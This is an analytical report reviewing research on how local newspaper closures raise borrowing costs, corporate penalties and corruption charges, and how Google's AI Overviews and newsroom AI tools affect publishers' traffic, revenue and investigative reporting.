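One ordinary fine raises the penalty measure 14 times as much as the violation measure, and the 15.2 percent rise in the penalty measure is about 14 times the 1.1 percent rise in the violation measure. Closures would produce both results if they led to roughly 1.5 extra fines a year for every 100 facilities, with no change in the size of a typical fine. The 15.2 percent figure also depends on the unit of money. If the researchers had recorded penalties in thousands of dollars, the same extra fines would have produced a rise of about 4 percent.

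An extra 1.5 fines per 100 facilities is not trivial, because only five to ten in every 100 are fined in a normal year. The dollar value of the extra fines is much less certain. Heese and colleagues estimate about $1.24 million per closure, by applying the 15.2 percent to average penalties of $198,000 at each of the 41 facilities an average closure affected. But a few enormous settlements, the largest of them $2.6 billion, raise the average penalty. If the extra fines were of ordinary size, a closure would lead to roughly two more across those 41 facilities over three years, worth around $30,000 in total. Fines are also a poor guide to harm, since a $15,000 safety penalty can be for a machine that could kill someone.

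Heese and colleagues tested the result in several ways:

- Facilities in the two groups followed similar paths before the closures.
- The effect was strongest where the county had only one newspaper, and at larger companies, which reporters write about more.
- Comparing facilities of the same company in the same year gave almost the same estimate, so changes in company policy can't explain it.
- Safety inspections did not become more frequent, at least at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, so the extra violations probably don't come from extra visits.
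- Toxic releases rose by 18 percent at the 862 facilities with pollution data, although the evidence for this was only borderline.

The Craigslist test adds little evidence. Craigslist's arrival raised the chance of a newspaper closing outright by less than half a percentage point, and even that estimate was imprecise. With a link this weak, the test's estimate of the effects of closures could be almost any number.

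The small number of closures is the main reason for caution. The analysis has 164,128 yearly records but only 33 closures, 14 of them between 2007 and 2009, around the time of the financial crisis. The researchers compared places within the same state and year, which removes some of the crisis's effect, but a few unusual cities could still have a lot of influence on the result.

### Corruption charges

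In 2009 David Simon, a former *Baltimore Sun* reporter who created the television series *The Wire*, told a Senate subcommittee that the next 10 to 15 years would be "a halcyon era for state and local political corruption" (recalled in CJR's *When Local Newspapers Die, Corruption Festers*, 2025). *No News is Bad News* (Matherly and Greenwood, 2024) tested that prediction by tracking federal corruption charges from 1996 to 2018 and the closure of 65 major daily newspapers.

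The study compares federal court districts, some of which cover an entire state. After a major daily closed, a district had 7.3 percent more corruption cases for its population, 6.8 percent more charges and 6.0 percent more defendants than the trend in districts without a closure would predict. The average district had about 44 cases a year, so the increase was roughly three cases.

The two groups of districts showed no sign of diverging before the closures. Drug charges, which newspaper closures should not affect, did not change. The results were similar with a different list of corruption offences and with newer statistical methods that allow for closures in different years. Matherly and Greenwood then repeated the analysis in Brazil, where 65 daily newspapers closed between 2011 and 2021. Corruption cases rose there by about 13 percent, though with only borderline statistical support.

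The timing is harder to explain. Charges had clearly risen by the second or third year after a closure. But in the 1,383 cases whose charging documents the researchers checked, the alleged crimes had begun an average of about nine years before the charges and ended an average of 1.75 years before them. So much of the conduct behind the early rise must have started while the newspaper was still publishing. People who were already stealing may have grown bolder and become easier to catch, or something other than the closure may have contributed to the rise. The increase kept growing and was above 12 percent after ten years, which fits the deterrence explanation better, but those later estimates are based on fewer districts.

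Matherly and Greenwood tested two possible mechanisms, that worse people were running for office and that officials were getting less scrutiny, and found evidence of neither. Besides bribery, their list of offences includes embezzlement, fraud and schemes to defraud, which people outside government also commit.

To see whether online news had filled the gap, they also added the arrival of non-profit newsrooms, good and bad local news sites, Craigslist and the local news network Patch to the analysis. The effect of closures stayed about the same, and none of the newcomers was clearly linked to less corruption. Gao and colleagues found something similar for borrowing costs, which rose after closures whether or not a state's residents used the internet a lot.

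This is weaker evidence against online news than it sounds. The estimate for non-profit newsrooms is 4 percent fewer corruption cases, with a margin of error from about 12 percent fewer to 4 percent more, so these newsrooms might cancel out the effect of a closure or do nothing. The analysis also doesn't directly test whether a closure did less harm where a new outlet had already opened.

### When more prosecutions are good news

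Usher and Kim-Leffingwell (2024) interpret federal prosecutions in the opposite way. In *How Loud Does the Watchdog Bark?*, they treat a prosecution for public corruption as a sign that someone is keeping officials accountable. Using data from 2003 to 2019, they found no significant link between prosecutions and the number of newspaper jobs in a district, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Public corruption prosecutions rise where nonprofit news outlets flourish, research finds*. But prosecutions were more common where newspaper circulation was higher and where non-profit news outlets had more money, and they rose after a non-profit outlet opened.

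So one pair of researchers sees more charges after newspapers close and concludes that corruption has grown. The other sees more prosecutions where news outlets are stronger and concludes that oversight has improved. Both can be right, because the number of recorded offences depends on two things:

*recorded offences* = *offences committed* × *share that someone catches*

Losing a newspaper should increase the number of offences officials commit and reduce the share investigators catch, so recorded cases can fall while corruption rises. Suppose officials commit 100 offences and investigators catch 20 percent of them, which gives 20 cases. After the newspaper closes, officials commit 120 offences, and investigators, who no longer get tips from reporters, catch 15 percent, which gives 18 cases.

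Matherly and Greenwood reasonably reply that if closures make offences harder to detect and charges still rise, actual corruption must have risen by more than the charges. Heese and colleagues make the same argument about fines. The argument works as long as enforcement didn't become stricter for some other reason. For companies, the safety inspection figures are some evidence that it didn't. For corruption, Matherly and Greenwood interviewed current and former federal prosecutors, who said that such cases were always a top priority and mostly came to them from the FBI and other agencies, so a local newspaper closing would hardly change how they work.

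The same reasoning makes the null result on newspaper jobs difficult to use. If job losses led to more corruption and less detection in equal measure, prosecutions would stay the same. The two studies also counted different crimes, since Usher and Kim-Leffingwell looked only at abuses of public trust. The borrowing study is valuable partly because a bond's interest rate doesn't depend on anyone getting caught.

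### Voters and candidates

Newspapers also help hold politicians accountable through elections, though the best-known study found a smaller effect than one might expect. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2009) examined openings and closings of American dailies from 1869 to 2004. One additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, or 900 votes among 300,000 eligible voters. Most of the effect came from the first newspaper in a market. The effect on turnout in presidential elections shrank after radio and television arrived, but the effect in congressional elections stayed about the same, perhaps because broadcasters covered those races less.

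In the same data, Gentzkow and colleagues found no effect of partisan newspapers on party vote shares, and no clear evidence that newspapers help or hurt incumbents. The published version, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2011), focuses on 1869 to 1928. A town whose only daily closed in 1910 had no radio or internet, so these results apply only loosely to the present.

Studies disagree about whether newspapers help or hurt incumbents. The *Cincinnati Post* had just 27,000 readers when it closed at the end of 2007. In the suburbs that had relied on it most, turnout fell, fewer people ran for local office and incumbents became more likely to win again, according to The Dish's *How Much Do Newspapers Matter?* (2009). The economists who studied the closure warned that their results were "statistically imprecise." In Italy, Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio found in *Meet the Press* (2014) that the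 arrival of a newspaper helped sitting mayors get re-elected, raised turnout and made municipal government more efficient.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Well-informed voters can vote out bad mayors and keep good ones, and a mayor who expects them to pay attention may do a better job and deserve to win. Re-election rates are therefore a poor measure of accountability, and turnout is only a little better, because people can vote without knowing much. Gao and colleagues cite some direct evidence on knowledge from Mondak and from Hayes and Lawless, who found that voters were less informed where local coverage had shrunk. They also cite Snyder and Strömberg, who found that politicians with less press coverage did less for their constituents, and that their districts then received less federal money.

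Other evidence is only correlational. The University of Florida's *Dark Deserts* reports that agencies are more likely to break public records laws in states with fewer newspapers per head. The UK government's *Local news provision and local public service performance* reports that more local news in Britain is associated with higher turnout in local elections, but that there is little research on whether it improves local government. Places with an active civic life probably both support newspapers and vote more, so neither finding shows what would happen if a newspaper closed.

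### Are closures a fair test?

Newspapers don't close at random, but the places that lost one were not obviously in economic decline. In the data of Gao and colleagues, population, jobs and wages all grew slightly faster in counties with a closure than in others. Closures were somewhat more common in recessions. The four recession years made up about a fifth of the period and had 28 percent of the closures. Comparing places within the same year mostly corrects for this.

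The three main studies also overlap. They all cover American dailies over similar periods, and the borrowing and company studies both include the *Rocky Mountain News* as an example. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experiments would be. It is still more likely than not that closures made local government a little more expensive and misconduct somewhat more common, though the direction of these effects is better supported than any of the exact percentages.

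Opening new newspapers may not reverse the damage. Gao and colleagues found 42 counties where the number of dailies rose, and borrowing costs there fell by one basis point, a change indistinguishable from zero. They note that the new newspapers were small, while those that closed had often existed for decades.

Closures are also a crude measure of lost reporting. Gao and colleagues searched the archives of newspapers that later shut and counted stories about local government budgets. They found about 150 a year until two years before closure, 130 the year before and 80 in the year of closure. Much of the oversight had gone before the newspapers closed, so the measured effect of closing is probably too small. Newsrooms in the comparison counties were shrinking too, but the studies treat those newspapers as intact.

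The effect of a closure seems to depend on how many reporters are left. Borrowing costs rose by 8.3 basis points after most closures, but by only 3.2, which was not statistically significant, when the closure was a merger and many of the journalists presumably kept their jobs. The estimated effect on company penalties also fell, from 15 to 11 percent, when Heese and colleagues counted mergers, cuts in print days and moves online as closures.

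Research on staff cuts supports this. The Journalist's Resource describes a study by the political scientist Erik Peterson of 70 American newspapers between 1994 and 2014, which found that every 12 reporters lost was associated with 500 fewer political stories a year. It also describes a study by Meghan Rubado and Jay Jennings of 246 mayoral elections in 46 Californian cities. Fewer candidates ran where the local newspaper had severely cut its staff, and winning margins were smaller where there were more reporters. The second study covered only 11 newspapers, so its findings are suggestive at best.

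AI is likely to reduce newspapers' income gradually, so many will probably shrink before they close, if they close at all. The damage from shrinking can't be estimated by scaling down the results of the closure studies. Losing half the reporters might do less than half the damage of a closure if editors protect their most useful work. But it could do most of the damage, because the Craigslist study found that newspapers cut political reporting first.

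## AI answers in search and the income of news sites

Newspapers that survived the loss of classified advertising now depend partly on visits to their websites. Suppose someone asks Google why the president of the local school board resigned. AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search links, may summarise the local newspaper's story in three sentences and link to it. The reader learns what happened without visiting the newspaper's site, so the newspaper loses the advertising income from that visit and a chance that the reader will return and eventually subscribe. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can have the same effect without showing any search results.

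Google gave AI Overviews to all American users in May 2024, and more than two billion people worldwide now see them. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared on 13.7 percent of these searches, but on 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions. At least half of the pages they cited carried display advertising, so a publisher often loses money when a reader doesn't click through. Google's own advertisements stayed on the results page, sometimes above the overview.

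Chatbots and other AI tools supplied an average of only 0.4 percent of visits to the 50 biggest US news sites in July 2026, according to *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026).

### What happened to Wikipedia

The best evidence on how much traffic AI Overviews take from a whole website comes from Wikipedia, which publishes monthly counts of the visits its articles get from search engines. American users got AI Overviews before German and French users did. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, therefore compared English articles with the German and French versions of the same articles, in another use of difference-in-differences. They had about 500,000 English–German pairs and 531,000 English–French pairs, with thirteen months of data starting in December 2023. They estimated

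*expected search visits* = exp[α + δ + β · (*English* × *after*)]

α is an article's usual popularity in one language, and δ is whatever raised or lowered traffic in both languages that month. *English* × *after* is 1 for English articles from May 2024 onwards and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra change in English traffic. β was −0.056 in the comparison with German, which means 5.45 percent fewer search visits to English articles. The fall was 4.82 percent in the comparison with French. Together, the two estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits a month.

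When the economists tested a false launch date of March 2024, they found no drop, which suggests that English traffic was not already falling. But thirteen months of data cover each season only once, so the economists can't rule out that English speakers always search less than Germans at certain times of year. The estimate also depends on the comparison language. A shorter comparison with Japanese gave a fall of 16.5 percent, which the economists treat as evidence that traffic fell, but not of how much.

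A version of the study from February 2026 put the loss at 15 percent, a figure that Xu and colleagues, among others, still quote. That version counted all visits, not just those from search, and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese in absolute numbers. The average English article lost 242 daily visits, falling from 1,458 to 1,216. The average article in the other four languages lost about 21, falling from about 153 to 133. The gap of 221 visits is 15 percent of the English starting level. But articles in the other languages had far fewer visits to lose. In percentage terms, visits fell by 16.6 percent in English and 13.5 percent in the others, so most of the apparent effect disappears. The newer version compares percentages, and its estimate of about 5 percent is much more believable.

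### Hiding the answers from some users

The 5 percent is an average over all English-language search visits, including visits from outside the United States and from searches where Google showed no overview. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on the effect of seeing an overview. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. In both groups, more than 95 percent noticed no change or weren't sure.

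| Clicks to outside websites per search | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that triggered an overview (42%) | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| All other searches | 0.63 | 0.66, no clear difference |

An AI overview cut clicks by 38 percent. A revision in June 2026 raised the figure to 39.8 percent, according to PPC Land, an online marketing trade site. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. People did not search more often when they had overviews, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks.

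If the small difference in the second row is chance, the table implies about 16 percent fewer clicks over all searches. That is three times the Wikipedia estimate, but the two are compatible because Overviews were less common in 2024. Outside audits from 2025 found them on about 18 percent of searches. A 38 percent drop in clicks on those searches would be a drop of about 7 percent overall, before allowing for Wikipedia's many readers outside the United States. Most of the gap between the two estimates may reflect how often Google shows Overviews, in which case the losses will grow if Google shows them more.

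The experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Wikipedia study, but it covered only desktop users of one browser, most of whom take online surveys for money. It also counted clicks to all kinds of websites, not only news sites. A third group, whose searches went to Google's conversational AI Mode, clicked through to outside websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual. The size of that effect is uncertain because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways around the extension.

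### Would news sites lose more than Wikipedia?

News sites have some protection from losing visits to AI answers. Google limits AI overviews on sensitive or fast-changing topics, and Xu and colleagues found markedly fewer of them on political searches. Search also supplies only about 30 percent of visits to the biggest American news sites, compared with 70 to 80 percent for Wikipedia by industry estimates. A 5 percent fall in search visits would reduce a typical large news site's total traffic by only about 1.5 percent.

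However, being cited in AI answers may not help a site much. Wikipedia lost visits even though it is one of the sources that AI answers cite most. Agarwal and Sen reported in ProMarket that links inside AI Overviews drew only about 8 percent of clicks in the experiment. Google is also putting AI summaries in places that neither study covered. In June 2026 it began replacing some publishers' links in Discover, its news feed for phones, with short AI-written posts. *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a post that grouped 14 publishers' stories about Jennifer Lopez at a concert. The search specialist who spotted the post could open only one of the stories, although they had taken different angles.

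The protection for political stories may also help political reporters less than it seems. A newspaper's website may earn more from film listings, recipes and school holiday dates than from council meetings, and AI answers can easily replace visits to those pages. Political reporting can then lose the income that subsidises it, even if Google never summarises a political story.

### The industry's larger numbers

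Publishers usually quote bigger falls than 5 percent. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, presents a study by the Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, use estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, as Tobitt does. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, gave its own figures to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*. These numbers measure very different things:

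| Source | What it measures | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Online publishers' study, in Reeves | Google search referrals to eight UK publishing groups, first to second quarter of 2025 | 7.1% |
| Similarweb, in Flynn and Fischer | Visits to top US news sites, November 2024 to August 2026 | 30% |
| Similarweb, in Tobitt | Monthly visits to the 50 biggest US news sites, July 2024 to July 2026 | 37% |
| Medill Local News Initiative, 2025 | Web traffic to 100 of the largest newspapers, over four years | More than 45% |
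| DMG Media, in Abu-Fadel | Share of people who clicked a link they saw in search, 2025 | Up to 89% |

DMG Media's 89 percent is the most dramatic figure but the least informative about total traffic, because it is the maximum fall in a click rate. If clicks fell by 89 percent on searches that had brought in a tenth of a site's search visits, and stayed the same on the rest, the site would lose about 9 percent of its search visits.

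The British forecast that Google traffic will halve by the third quarter of 2027 assumes ten quarterly falls of 7.1 percent in a row (0.929¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). A single change from winter to spring is weak evidence for that, since people may always read less news in spring. The study came out in July 2026 but its data ended a year earlier, so the forecast could have been tested against four more quarters.

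The chart in Flynn and Fischer shows a 30% drop in visits, from 68 million to 47.6 million. The *New York Times* alone had 406 million visits in July 2026, so these figures can't be monthly totals for all the sites together. They are probably averages per site or per day, so only the percentage is useful.

The 50 percent drop in Medill's 2026 report, which Editor & Publisher covered, seems to be an update of the 45 percent figure from 2025. The 2025 figure covered a four-year period that began well before Google launched AI Overviews.

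### Why traffic fell further than AI can explain

Traffic to the 50 biggest news sites peaked at 4.9 billion visits in July 2024, 23 percent more than a year earlier, even though AI Overviews had been available to all Americans for two months. A presidential campaign was under way, and Joe Biden withdrew from it that month. In July 2026 the sites had 3.1 billion visits, 37 percent below the peak but only about 22 percent below July 2023. The other Similarweb series also exaggerates the decline, because it starts in November 2024, the month of the election. Elections can have a large effect on readership. Even in the 2026 midterms, Election Day traffic on one network of local news sites was 61 percent above the daily average, according to Editor and Publisher's *When the news matters most, people still turn to local media* (2026).

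Other kinds of visits fell as well. Search supplied about 32 percent of visits in 2024 and 30 percent in 2026, on average across the 50 sites. Applying those shares to the totals gives a rough split:

- search visits: 1.57 billion to 0.93 billion, a fall of 0.64 billion
- all other visits: 3.33 billion to 2.17 billion, a fall of 1.16 billion

Search accounts for only about a third of the lost visits, and AI Overviews caused only part of the fall in search visits. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) also found that direct visits to publishers, from people who type in the address or use a bookmark, kept falling after May 2024. Total visits had already dropped after early 2023.

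Facebook has shown its users less news for several years, and many people have lost interest in news. Horowitz reports in *Digital Grabs an Increasing Share of Local News' Audience* that 21 percent of Americans now follow local news closely, down from nearly 40 percent in 2016.

Traffic to individual sites also changes for local reasons. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Local newspaper traffic keeps falling, but some outlets posted sharp gains* that visits to the *Bozeman Daily Chronicle* in Montana rose by 49 percent in the month it launched a simpler website. Visits to PennLive, in Pennsylvania, rose by 78 percent in August 2026 but were still about a third below the previous August.

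AI may still have caused some of the fall in direct visits. People may ask a chatbot instead of opening a newspaper's site, and someone who never finds a newspaper through search won't bookmark it. No study has measured either effect on news sites. If the Wikipedia study and the experiment are taken as rough limits, AI Overviews have probably reduced search visits to large American news sites by 5 to 16 percent, and all visits by about 2 to 5 percent. That loss is real, but much smaller than the 37 percent that people often blame on AI.

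### Google's account

Google disputes that it is taking traffic away from websites. Its head of search, Liz Reid, has said that overall click volume is "relatively stable" and that people who click after seeing an overview make "higher-quality clicks". A 2025 Pew Research Center study found that 8 percent of people who saw an AI summary clicked a traditional link, half the rate of those who saw none (Fortune, 2025). Google said the study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The complaint is partly reasonable, because searches that trigger a summary differ from those that don't, and people might click less on those searches even without one. The randomised experiment avoids that problem and still found a large drop.

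Even if total clicks were stable, news sites could also have lost heavily while other kinds of sites gained. Outsiders can't check this without Google's own records. The experiment did test the claim about quality, by measuring how often people went straight back to the search page, how often they left within ten seconds, and how long they stayed. PPC Land reports no clear difference between the groups on any of these measures. People also rated their searches just as highly with the overviews hidden.

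The history of Google News partly supports Google's position. Publishers once made similar complaints about that service, which listed headlines and links, but when it became unavailable in Spain in 2014, visits to Spanish publishers fell, so it had been helping them. Readers of Google News had to click to get the story, however, whereas an overview often gives them enough to stop there. The best remaining argument that publishers could recover some of the loss is that AI answers may lead people to search more over several years, which a two-week experiment is too short to test.

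### From visits to reporters

Nobody has measured how many reporting jobs AI answers have eliminated, but a rough calculation can show which numbers matter. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher earns $9 to $31 in display advertising per thousand page views. They multiply typical figures for advertisements per page, the share of ad spaces sold, ad prices, and the publisher's share of the revenue. The example below uses $20.

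The small newsroom has 300,000 visits a month, about as many as the *Bozeman Daily Chronicle* had in August 2026. The large one has 25 million, like the *Los Angeles Times* in September. The other figures are assumptions. Search supplies 30 percent of visits, and each lost visit is one lost page view. One search visit in 2,000 leads to a subscription worth $100, and a reporter costs $80,000 a year.

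| Fall in search visits | Small newsroom: yearly loss | Large newsroom: yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Wikipedia study) | $1,100 in advertising, $3,800 with subscriptions | $90,000 in advertising, $315,000 with subscriptions (4 reporters) |
| 16% (experiment, all searches) | $3,500, or $12,100 with subscriptions | $288,000, or $1 million with subscriptions (13 reporters) |
| 42% (actual fall at the 50 biggest sites since 2024, from all causes) | $9,100, or $31,800 with subscriptions | $756,000, or $2.6 million with subscriptions (33 reporters) |

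The small newsroom loses less than half a reporter's pay even in the worst case. Small newspapers have few online visits to lose. Printing costs and falling print advertising are more immediate threats to them. The large newsroom could lose a whole investigative team. If its managers respond as newspapers did to Craigslist, they will cut political reporting first.

Most of the loss in the table comes from subscriptions, where the evidence is weakest. If one search visit in 10,000 leads to a subscription, the subscription losses shrink by four-fifths. Publishers know how often their own search visitors subscribe, but no public study measures how AI Overviews change that rate.

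The limited data on revenue doesn't yet show a drop to match the fall in traffic. In a survey by the Local Media Consortium, a trade group, 72 percent of publishers said their digital revenue had risen or held steady in 2025 (*Local Media Industry Looks to Optimize Cross-Platform Ad Growth in 2026*, 2026). Publishers may have found other digital income, such as newsletters and sponsored content, or subscribers may be slow to leave. The survey also reports a 383 percent increase in publishers naming subscriptions as a top challenge, but that could be growth from a small base, such as a rise from 5 percent of publishers to 24 percent.

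Some businesses blame AI directly for their losses. Xu and colleagues mention the music site Stereogum, which attributed a 70 percent loss of advertising revenue to AI Overviews, and a travel blog that closed after losing 90 percent of its traffic. Neither did watchdog work, and both depended heavily on pages that an AI answer can replace.

McClatchy, one of the largest American newspaper chains, is a more worrying case for oversight. Keierleber (2026) reports in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* that executives told employees in November 2026 that local journalism was no longer a viable business model and that they planned to rebuild the company around AI. But the chain had already gone through bankruptcy in 2020, so AI answers may have added to its troubles but did not start them.

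### Complaints, lawsuits and opting out

Publishers have made little progress against AI Overviews in American courts. Penske Media, which owns the technology site The Verge among other titles, sued Google in September 2025. It argued that Google coerces publishers into supplying material for AI answers without payment while reducing the traffic they depend on. Abu-Fadel reports that by late October 2026, Judge Amit Mehta had dismissed antitrust claims from Penske and the homework-help company Chegg, and had rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers.

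To win such a case, a publisher that has proved it lost traffic must also define the market in which Google has power and show that Google used that power to exclude competitors. Agarwal and Sen say their experiment addresses neither point.

European regulators have taken up the issue too. In June 2025, the Independent Publishers Alliance and two campaign groups complained to the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). That December, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work for AI without fair payment or a workable way to refuse. The CMA proposed giving publishers the right to keep their work out of AI Overviews. Google now lets sites exclude their content from both AI Overviews and AI Mode, an option it expanded under pressure from British regulators.

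Agarwal and Sen doubt that opting out will bring many readers back. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write an overview from other sites, and the newspaper loses its link there. Publishers might do better if they all withdrew together, but each has a reason to stay in while the others leave. It is also unclear whether opting out could eventually hurt a site's place in the ordinary results. The two economists suggest that regulators consider ways to make links to sources much more prominent. They add that payments from Google could replace some lost advertising income but would not give a newspaper new subscribers.

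Opting out of Google's AI summaries should work best for a newspaper with an exclusive story, because Google has no other source for the answer. The advantage lasts only until another site rewrites the story and lets Google summarise it.

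## AI inside the newsroom

AI takes readers away from newspapers, but it can also cut the papers' costs. A newsroom could use the savings to keep investigating on a smaller income, or its owner could take them as profit and employ fewer reporters. The outcome depends partly on which tasks AI can do and partly on who decides how to spend the savings.

### One investigation, task by task

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a long series of steps by itself, such as searching a database, writing a program and checking the result. The table splits an investigation into eight tasks. Its entries on what agents could do in late 2026 are judgments, not measurements.

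| Task | What an AI agent can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | Scan contracts, court filings and social media for oddities | Being someone a frightened employee will risk talking to |
| Records request | Draft the request, track deadlines, write the appeal | Suing the agency when it refuses |
| Document reading | Read, translate and sort every page | Checking the pages the story relies on |
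| Data work | Clean tables, match names, run the analysis | Finding out how officials really fill in the forms |
| Interviews | Prepare questions, transcribe, find contradictions | Winning a source's trust and keeping a promise of secrecy |
| Verification | Trace each sentence to a document, look for contrary evidence | Visiting places and questioning people who left no documents |
| Legal review | Mark risky sentences and suggest safer ones | A lawyer who answers for the advice |
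| Publication | Draft, edit and translate the story | A publisher who decides to run it and can be sued |

Machine learning can now do the data analysis and much of the fact-checking in reporting, but it still can't obtain what people want to keep secret. *Chaos and Credibility*, a 2025 article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, overstates this limit when it argues that reporting with multiple sources, data analysis and fact-checking "simply can't be replicated by machine learning."

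Two of the investigations GIJN describes depended on that kind of access, which faster reading would not have secured. Lighthouse Reports, based in the Netherlands, investigated software that European governments use to look for welfare fraud. Its reporters went to court, complained to ombudsmen and waited over a year before they could get inside a system and show that it discriminated by ethnicity, age and gender. The Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call needed six whistleblowers to reveal how the army used an AI program called Lavender to choose bombing targets in Gaza.

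This limits how much AI can save. If reading and data work make up a share *s* of an investigation's cost, and AI cuts the cost of those tasks by a fraction *r*, then

*new cost* = *old cost* × (1 − *s* · *r*)

Suppose reading accounts for 40 percent of an investigation's cost (*s*) and AI cuts the cost of that reading by 90 percent (*r*). Both figures are invented. A $100,000 investigation would then cost $64,000. Even if the reading became free, the investigation would still cost $60,000. The savings are largest for investigations based on huge collections of files, and smallest for those that depend on one nervous source.

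### Records nobody could read

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) have added AI to Datashare and Aleph, the tools they use to search leaked and public records. According to GIJN, these tools have helped reporters in many countries mine millions of records. At one minute each, a million records would take one person about eight years of full-time work, so without software, reporters would realistically have to leave most of them unread.

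Smaller organisations can do similar work. Ibrahim Helal investigated fake accounts for the Arabi Facts Hub after the death of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah. He used AI models to search thousands of posts on X for patterns in timing, repetition and connections between accounts. He also grouped the accounts by writing style, which revealed clusters of commercial accounts that someone had probably hired. He traced the campaign to Saudi Arabia and Iran. One person could read a few thousand posts, but comparing every account with every other by hand is much harder, since 1,000 accounts make 499,500 pairs.

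Other reporters describe more modest benefits. Jeremy Jojola, a television reporter in Denver, told GIJN that ChatGPT gave him a list of experts in five seconds, while a Google search might have taken 40 minutes. Blanchard, a McClatchy reporter in Idaho, used AI to list every guest on a podcast that interviews politicians who avoid newspapers. She was delighted with the list, but told Columbia Journalism Review, "I have not found a whole lot that's super useful."

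GIJN gives no staff hours, costs or error rates for its examples, and several come from people who had taken its training course. The examples show that AI can help with investigations, but not how much money it saves. To judge the savings, a newsroom would need to count two kinds of error, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 500 of 100,000 records contain evidence of wrongdoing. An AI agent finds 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, so reporters receive 450 useful records and 995 false alarms. Checking all 1,445 at five minutes each would take them about 120 hours, whereas reading the whole collection at two minutes a record would take over 3,300. Having a reporter check every flagged record before publication should protect innocent people from false accusations.

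But the agent also missed 50 useful records, which are now mixed in with 98,555 that nobody plans to open. Reporters who read a random 2,000 of those should expect to find just one of the missed records. These omissions matter little if the story needs only a few clear examples, but a great deal if the newspaper wants to say how often something happened, as the *News & Observer* did when it counted killings by people on probation, or to report that an agency has done nothing wrong.

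### When AI writes the story

In 2025 the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio* published what it called the first newspaper generated entirely by AI. GIJN reports that the software wrote the stories and headlines and made up quotes from people who don't exist. *Il Foglio* presented this as an experiment, so few readers can have been badly misled. An editor who tried to phone the people quoted would have caught the fabrications, but such checks use up some of the savings from automated writing.

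In 2024 McClatchy, the newspaper chain that plans to rebuild itself around AI, bought Trend Hunter, a company that generates "AI-powered trend reports" about consumer products. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that articles about dubious health trends, credited to Trend Hunter staff, have since appeared across the websites of McClatchy newspapers. Trend Hunter also runs a shop, where Keierleber found "magic mushroom coffee" for $34.99, and the newspapers' social media accounts have promoted its products. A fact-checker could correct a false health claim, but could not stop a company from using a newspaper's name to sell products.

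McClatchy's main AI tool for news is the Content Scaling Agent, which mostly turns reporters' articles into shorter versions. The company's instructions compare it to a word processor and require a person to review its output, according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. One technical analysis that Mills Rodrigo cites found that AI-generated material made up as much as 20 percent of the articles on the *Miami Herald* and *Kansas City Star* sites. The tool can't find new stories, because each summary is based on a reporter's article.

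In 2025 the *Herald* also hired an "AI-assisted reporter" to oversee automated stories. A colleague told Mills Rodrigo that by July 2026 the reporter was simply covering real estate.

### What large publishers did from 2022 to 2024

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, by the economists Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman, is the most detailed study of how publishers have responded to AI. It covers 30 large publishers, including CNN, the *New York Times*, ESPN and BuzzFeed, but no small local newspapers. It focuses mainly on the period from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the launch of AI Overviews in May 2024. The study combines estimates of visits to the publishers' websites with archived copies of their pages and records of their job advertisements.

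Many of these publishers first tried to keep AI companies out. Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors, or crawlers, to stay away from some or all of a website's pages. About three-quarters of the 30 publishers used it to turn away OpenAI's crawlers at some point, most of them starting in the second half of 2023. Because they started in different weeks, Zhao and Berman could use difference-in-differences to compare publishers that had blocked the crawlers with those that had not. The table gives the average effect of blocking on weekly visits over the first six weeks.

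| Source of visit data | Change in visits after blocking | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Similarweb | −7% | −13% to −1% |
| Semrush | −7% | −13% to +1% |
| Comscore, which follows real households | −6% | −14% to +2% |

Publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost visits. The Comscore panel, which tracks only people, shows a similar drop, so the loss of the crawlers' own visits can't explain it there, though the panel's margin of error includes zero. Zhao and Berman also assigned the publishers random blocking dates 50 times, and none of those runs produced as large a fall. Past traffic didn't predict which publishers would block, and 19 of the 24 that did changed nothing else at the time in the file they used to block crawlers.

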